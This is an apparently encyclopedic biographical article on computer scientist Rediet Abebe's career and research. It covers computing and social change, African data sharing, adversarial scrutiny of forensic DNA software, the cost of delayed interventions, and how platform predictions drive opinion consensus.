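Computing can serve as a **synecdoche**, a part that stands for a whole, when a piece of technology gets people to look at an older problem. Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* describes automated systems that decide on welfare in Indiana, rank homeless people for housing in Los Angeles and flag families for child-abuse investigations in Pennsylvania. Her main subject is poverty, and Abebe and colleagues suspect that the book found more readers because it approached poverty through algorithms. Readers may then blame the software and forget the policy behind it.

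### How far the reply succeeds

The paper makes a good case that technical research can question existing institutions. The theorem on risk scores counts against a whole class of policies. In another of the paper's cases, computing scholars told US immigration officials that no algorithm could reliably judge whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society", and the government later abandoned its plan to use one.

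The paper does less to answer the worry about root causes. In most of its successful examples, research exposes, corrects or stops a piece of technology. Stopping the visa software, for example, prevented a harm but left immigration policy in place. The example closest to structural change is in a footnote about Los Angeles, where the system for ranking homeless people contributed to a city report and funding for low-income housing then increased. The paper does not show that the system caused the increase.

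Abebe's subsidy model has the same limit. It can help people debate which households should come first, but it takes the budget as given and does not explain why so many households have no savings. "Roles for Computing in Social Change" also offers no way to tell in advance whether a study will draw attention to a social problem or away from it. Abebe and her coauthors acknowledge most of these risks and call the roles "intentionally modest", so the fairest reading is that the paper shows computing can support wider change but gives little evidence of how often it does.

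### Data sharing in Africa

In *Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa* (2021), Abebe and six co-authors applied a similar criticism to efforts to open up African data. Supporters often blame slow progress on a lack of education, training and equipment. The paper argues that this explanation, given largely by people outside the continent, hides differences in power. Researchers and companies have often taken data from African communities and kept most of the benefit, so people there may have good reasons not to share.

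"Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa" uses interviews with African data experts to create fictional characters whose experiences complicate the usual account of data sharing. The paper traces barriers to sharing to the legacies of colonialism and slavery, a failure to invest in trust, and data policies designed for Western countries. The fictional characters protect the people interviewed and show how several obstacles can affect one person's career, but not how common each obstacle is.

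Some of this applies to Abebe's earlier work. In their paper, she and Goldner had described the problem in developing countries largely as a lack of good data. The 2021 paper deals with who controls such data and who gains from it, which her study of health searches, based on Microsoft's records, had mostly not addressed. The 2021 paper also drew on her networks, since EAAMO lists several of her co-authors, including Abeba Birhane and George Obaido, among its former organisers.

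### Advisory work and honors

In 2019 Abebe served on a working group on AI that advised the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. One recommendation in the group's final report that December was that biomedical datasets come with "datasheets" explaining how the data were collected and what they are suitable for. Gebru and colleagues had proposed such datasheets in 2018. Because the report was a collective work, it does not show which recommendations Abebe influenced.

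In 2019, MIT Technology Review named Abebe one of its 35 Innovators Under 35, and Bloomberg named her "one to watch" in its Bloomberg 50 list. Namara later made the MIT Technology Review list too, for his work on the Black in AI academic programme, according to the University of Maryland's *The Discipline of Becoming an Expert*.

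## Appointments at Harvard, Berkeley and Tübingen

Abebe has held posts at three universities since Cornell. Some of the dates overlap, and others are uncertain.

| Post | Dates |
| --- | --- |
| Junior Fellow, Harvard Society of Fellows | From 2019, probably to 2022 or later |
| Assistant professor, University of California, Berkeley | Announced by May 2020; in post by April 2022; leaving date unknown |
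| Professor, University of Tübingen, and group leader, ELLIS Institute Tübingen | In Tübingen by March 2025 |

### Harvard and Berkeley

The Harvard Society of Fellows elected Abebe a Junior Fellow in 2019. The Society funds early-career scholars, normally for three years, to do research of their choice. Going by its list of current and former fellows, she was the second Junior Fellow with a doctorate in computer science, and the first female and first Black computer scientist to hold the fellowship.

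Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences hired Abebe as an assistant professor. According to a May 2020 Cornell Chronicle article, she was the department's first Black female professor and the second in the college of engineering. She led a research group there called BEAAMO, after the EAAMO conference.

A Berkeley biography quoted in InterAccess's *Terra Firma* database dates Abebe's Harvard fellowship to 2019–22 and lists it alongside her Berkeley post. In a biography written in or after April 2022, the Simons Foundation still called her a Junior Fellow and said she was on leave from Berkeley. She may have interrupted the fellowship to start at Berkeley and then returned to it, but the dates of her leave are not public.

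### Algorithms on trial

In April 2022 Abebe became one of that year's 28 Andrew Carnegie Fellows, with a project called "Algorithms on Trial" about statistical software whose output prosecutors use as evidence in criminal cases. According to the Carnegie Corporation, she planned to analyse large legal databases, focusing on hearings where judges decide which evidence a jury may see. The project was to produce a public platform covering thousands of software tools, with their known problems and affidavits that public defenders could file in court.

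Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, set out how a defence lawyer could test such a tool. Their main example is software for analysing DNA. If several people have touched a door handle, a swab picks up a mixture of their DNA. The software compares the mixture with the defendant's DNA and estimates:

likelihood ratio = (probability of this mixture if the defendant contributed) ÷ (probability if an unrelated person did instead)

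A ratio of 1,000 means that the mixture is 1,000 times as probable if the defendant contributed as if they did not. The odds of guilt also depend on the other evidence, so they are not necessarily 1,000 to one.

The creator of one such program, STRmix, says it has been used in more than 220,000 cases worldwide. In a 2016 case, two leading programs produced different conclusions from the same DNA sample.

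Defence lawyers have trouble finding out whether the software was right in their client's case. If they get the source code, they can look for programming mistakes, but reading code does not reveal how often a program gives wrong answers. Validation studies measure errors, but the people who run them often have a stake in the result. A review by the US standards institute, NIST, listed eight validation studies of a program called TrueAllele. The chief executive of the company that makes it co-authored seven, and the eighth includes thanks to him for his guidance. Even an independent study could mislead a court, because a low average error rate can hide bad results on samples like the defendant's.

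Abebe and her co-authors therefore proposed "robust adversarial testing". The defence chooses a family of sample types that resemble the sample in the case, and a check, such as a maximum error rate. The program passes only if it meets the check on every type in the family.

Suppose that a validation study, invented here, gives these results:

| People in the mixture | Samples | Wrong results | Error rate |
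| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Three | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Four | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All samples | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |

If the allowed error rate is up to 5 percent, the program passes the check on the study as a whole. But if four people contributed to the mixture in the defendant's case, the defence can put four-person mixtures in F, and the program fails.

The defence would first pool data from existing validation studies, then select samples that share features with the one in the case. If that sample contained 100 picograms of DNA, for instance, the defence could select test samples with 95 to 105 picograms, then keep only mixtures with the right number of people. Finally, it would choose what to measure, such as how often the program wrongly links an innocent person to a sample, and decide how many errors to accept.

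#### How hard should the test be?

The most contentious part of the proposal is that a program fails if there are too few matching samples to measure its error rate with confidence. Even a program that made no mistakes would need about 300 test samples to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its error rate was below 1 percent. The proposal's suggested starting point, a public database, has several hundred mixtures in total. NIST's reviewers also described more than 20 factors that affect how well these programs work, and 20 factors form 190 pairs. A determined defence lawyer could therefore make almost any program fail.

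Abebe and colleagues recognise that too many narrow tests would rule out all statistical software. They expect the law of evidence to limit these tests, since a prosecutor can ask the court to exclude any that are irrelevant to the case. They don't resolve how to handle disagreements about relevance, which seem likely to be common. Still, a jury has good reason to be cautious if nobody has tested a program on samples like the defendant's, and the test would reveal that.

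#### Getting access to the software

None of this is possible if the defence cannot run the program. Several companies have used trade secret law to block requests for information about how their software works. Some also refuse research licences to independent academics, while telling judges that their tools have been peer-reviewed. In one case involving TrueAllele, the company at first offered to show the defence its source code only on a read-only iPad, with pen and paper for notes. A coalition of lawyers from across the country eventually won better terms, but most defendants cannot count on such help.

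The defence also lacks data and experts. Defence lawyers often cannot search national DNA databases for evidence of innocence, although police can search them for evidence of guilt. Few defence offices can afford technical staff, and the people who know a program best usually work for the company that sells it to the police. The Supreme Court has held that poor defendants facing the death penalty have a right to a state-funded psychiatric expert, but it is less clear whether defendants have a right to other kinds of expert.

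Abebe and her co-authors want judges to order disclosure and protect companies' secrets by restricting who may see the material. They also suggest that academics write general affidavits about each program's known faults and build ready-made tests, so that lawyers need not start from scratch. They call for public money so that public defenders' offices can hire technical staff, as the Legal Aid Society in New York has done. They support neutral oversight bodies, but argue that the defence is better placed to run these tests because its job is to look for weaknesses in the prosecution's case.

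The authors did not test any real program, so the paper does not show how many would fail. The Carnegie project was meant to go further, but it is unclear whether Abebe built the public platform. An undated California Policy Lab biography describes her as co-leading large-scale evaluations of machine learning systems in commercial, legal and policy settings. She acknowledged the Carnegie fellowship in later papers on the timing of aid and on public opinion, so it supported more than the courtroom work.

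Abebe's five co-authors included Rebecca Wexler, Angela Jin and John Miller at Berkeley. Another, Moritz Hardt, was already at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, the city where she took her next post.

### The move to Tübingen

The University of Tübingen linked Abebe to a W3 professorship, "Machine Learning and Intelligent Systems I", in a personnel notice from early 2025. W3 is the highest grade of professorship at a German university. ELLIS translates it as "full professor" in *Full Professor (W3) of Machine Learning and Intelligent Systems*, an advertisement for a chair with almost the same name.

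The entry gives her name and previous posts, followed by "auf die W 3-Professur" ("to the W3 professorship"). It has no verb, so it could describe either an offer or an appointment. An appointment is more likely, because entries with the same wording appear under the heading "Neu berufen" ("newly appointed") in the University of Tübingen's *Newsletter Uni Tübingen aktuell Nr. 3/2023* (2023). Either way, she took the job, and by November 2026 the Tübingen AI Center listed her as a professor at the university and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen.

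The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, an AI research institute, opened in July 2023 with €100 million from the Hector Foundation and €25 million from the state of Baden-Württemberg. Abebe heads its AI & Mechanisms group, according to the institute. The Tübingen AI Center's *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH as Hector-Endowed Fellows* lists four group leaders, all of whom started in autumn 2023, and she is not among them. In a March 2025 paper, she gave only Tübingen affiliations. She probably arrived between autumn 2023 and March 2025, although her professorship may have started later than her work at the institute.

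The personnel notice also lists her as an associate professor at Berkeley, while the Carnegie Corporation and the Simons Foundation call her an assistant professor. Berkeley may have promoted her after 2022, or the university in Tübingen may have got her title wrong. The date she formally left Berkeley is also unclear.

### The cost of waiting for better data

The March 2025 paper *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* has ties to all three of Abebe's workplaces. She wrote it with Ali Shirali, a Berkeley researcher who did the work while visiting Harvard, and Ariel Procaccia of Harvard.

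In Abebe's earlier income-shock model, the planner already knew how much danger each household was in, but here the planner has to estimate it. Each person has a fixed chance, p, of failing in each period, for example by being evicted or dropping out of school. The planner receives a new signal about everyone in each period, such as a missed rent payment, and can help a limited number of people. Waiting for more signals improves the estimates, but people who fail in the meantime can no longer be helped.

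Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe showed that the planner can get worse over time at ranking the people who are left. Suppose 20 tenants have a 50 percent chance of eviction each month, 40 have a 10 percent chance and 40 have a 5 percent chance. The first group is easy to spot, but after three months about 17 or 18 of them will have lost their homes. Nearly everyone left has a risk of either 10 or 5 percent, and it takes many months of rent records to tell these two groups apart.

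The authors derived a condition that must hold if another period of waiting is to improve the ranking. In simplified form, after t periods it is:

(variance of p) ÷ (1 − average p)² < C/t

Here C is a constant, and the full version also subtracts from the left side a term that shrinks as t grows. The left side reflects the harm done by losing the people at highest risk, and it is larger when risks are more unequal. The right side reflects what the planner learns from one more signal, and it falls over time because the tenth rent record adds less information than the first.

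Waiting also leaves less time for the help to do any good. If a housing voucher prevents eviction completely, its value over a period ending at time T is the chance that the tenant would otherwise have been evicted:

value = 1 − (1 − p)^(T − t)

For a tenant with a 10 percent monthly risk of eviction, a voucher at the start of a year prevents eviction with probability 0.72. If the tenant is still housed halfway through the year, a voucher given then prevents eviction with probability 0.47. The planner would therefore need much better targeting to make up for a six-month delay.

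If a planner must spend the whole budget at once, waiting eventually stops helping. That point comes earlier when risks are very unequal or the budget is large. For example, a planner who can help half the population doesn't need a very precise ranking. The result limits how long to wait, but it doesn't mean that a planner should always act immediately.

The model assumes that each person's risk stays the same and that one person's failure does not affect another's. It also assumes that failure removes people from the programme for good, which fits a scheme to prevent evictions better than one that can also rehouse people afterwards.

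### When predictions change opinions

In her most recent major paper, Abebe returned to opinion dynamics, which she had studied at Cornell. *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) adds an online platform to the kind of model she used in 2018. The platform predicts people's opinions and shows them matching content. The content influences them, they talk to their friends, and the platform learns from the opinions they then express. Researchers call predictions "performative" when they influence the outcomes they are meant to forecast.

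Each person has an innate opinion between 0 and 1 and a susceptibility to the platform, b, which is also between 0 and 1. At the start of each round:

starting opinion = (1 − b) × innate opinion + b × the platform's prediction

People then influence one another as in the 2018 model, except that this starting opinion replaces the innate one. In the simplest version, the platform's next prediction for each person is the opinion that person has just expressed.

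Two friends are enough to show the effect. One has an innate opinion of 0, the other has 1, and each gives equal weight to their own starting opinion and to the friend's current opinion. Solving the equations gives:

| Susceptibility to the platform (b) | Final opinions | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 and 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 |

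Without the platform, the friends move closer but never agree, because their innate opinions keep them apart. In the last row, the platform's prediction replaces their innate opinions. The first conversation cuts the gap to a third. The platform then returns the resulting opinions to them as their new starting points, and the next conversation cuts the gap to a ninth. The platform in this example only repeats the opinions people last gave it and isn't designed to make them agree.

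Wu and colleagues proved that this happens in any connected network as b approaches 1 for everyone, if each person gives some weight to their friends and some to their own starting opinion. At lower values of b, some disagreement remains. They also proved that, in networks where everyone has the same number of friends and the same susceptibilities, disagreement shrinks steadily as b rises while the average opinion stays the same.

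#### Influence between strangers

The platform can also connect people who do not influence each other in person. In the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026), Abebe and Mendler-Dünner give the example of someone who looks at five products on Amazon and then buys a laptop. A stranger who looks at the same five products the next day will probably see a recommendation for that laptop.

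In the model, the platform may observe only some people and predict that everyone else holds the average opinion of those it observes. For example, if that average is 0.5, a man who never listens to his friends and has an innate opinion of 0 and a platform susceptibility of 0.6 would end up at 0.3. When b reaches 1 for everyone, even people like him join the consensus.

This also makes deliberate manipulation more powerful. Take three friends, Anna, Ben and Clara, who all have innate opinions of 0 and again give equal weight to their starting opinions and to their friends' opinions. The platform always predicts 1 for Anna, who believes it completely. Clara doesn't use the platform. If Ben doesn't use it either, Clara's opinion rises to 0.2 through her conversations. If Ben uses it and fully accepts its predictions, Clara's opinion rises to 0.3, although the platform only shows Ben the opinion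 he last expressed. His shift towards Anna becomes his new starting point, and he passes it on to Clara. Wu and colleagues proved that when everyone in the network is connected to everyone else, the effect on someone like Clara always grows with the other users' susceptibility. An experiment that measured only the immediate effect on Clara would miss part of the platform's influence.

#### The simulations

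The researchers ran simulations on two real social networks. One consisted of 1,789 Yelp users who were connected as friends and had reviewed the restaurant Acme Oyster House. Their star ratings served as innate opinions. The other was a sample of 2,163 people from the social network Pokec, whose profiles included comments about smoking.

They compared perfect prediction with three more realistic methods: a simple average, linear regression and gradient boosting, a machine learning method. They trained these methods on 80 percent of the users and used them to predict the opinions of the other 20 percent. Each simulation had 50 rounds of retraining, with 100 steps of peer influence per round. When everyone was fully susceptible to the platform, disagreement on the Yelp network fell almost to zero under all four methods, so the consensus does not depend on perfect prediction.

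The simulations provide much less evidence about how people behave. The researchers used real friendships and initial opinions, but they assumed how strongly people are influenced and did not measure how far a recommendation moves a person's opinion. In their standard set-up, they drew people's susceptibility to friends and to the platform from distributions centred on 0.9, which is very high. At 0.5, the two friends in the example above end up 0.20 apart, which is still more than half the gap that remains without the platform.

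The model also assumes that people always move towards what they see. If they sometimes react against it, or if the platform promotes extreme content because it attracts more attention, opinions could move further apart. Abebe and Mendler-Dünner nevertheless wrote on the ELLIS Institute's website that their work exposes "a primary driver of unexplained homogenization observed in networks". That goes beyond their evidence, because they showed that prediction can produce agreement, but not that it has done so on a real platform.

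As one next step, the paper suggests combining the model with Abebe's 2018 idea of changing how easily people are persuaded. Mendler-Dünner, a member of the team, left Tübingen for a professorship at ETH Zurich in September 2026, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *From First PI to Full Professor*, but remains affiliated with the institute for another year.
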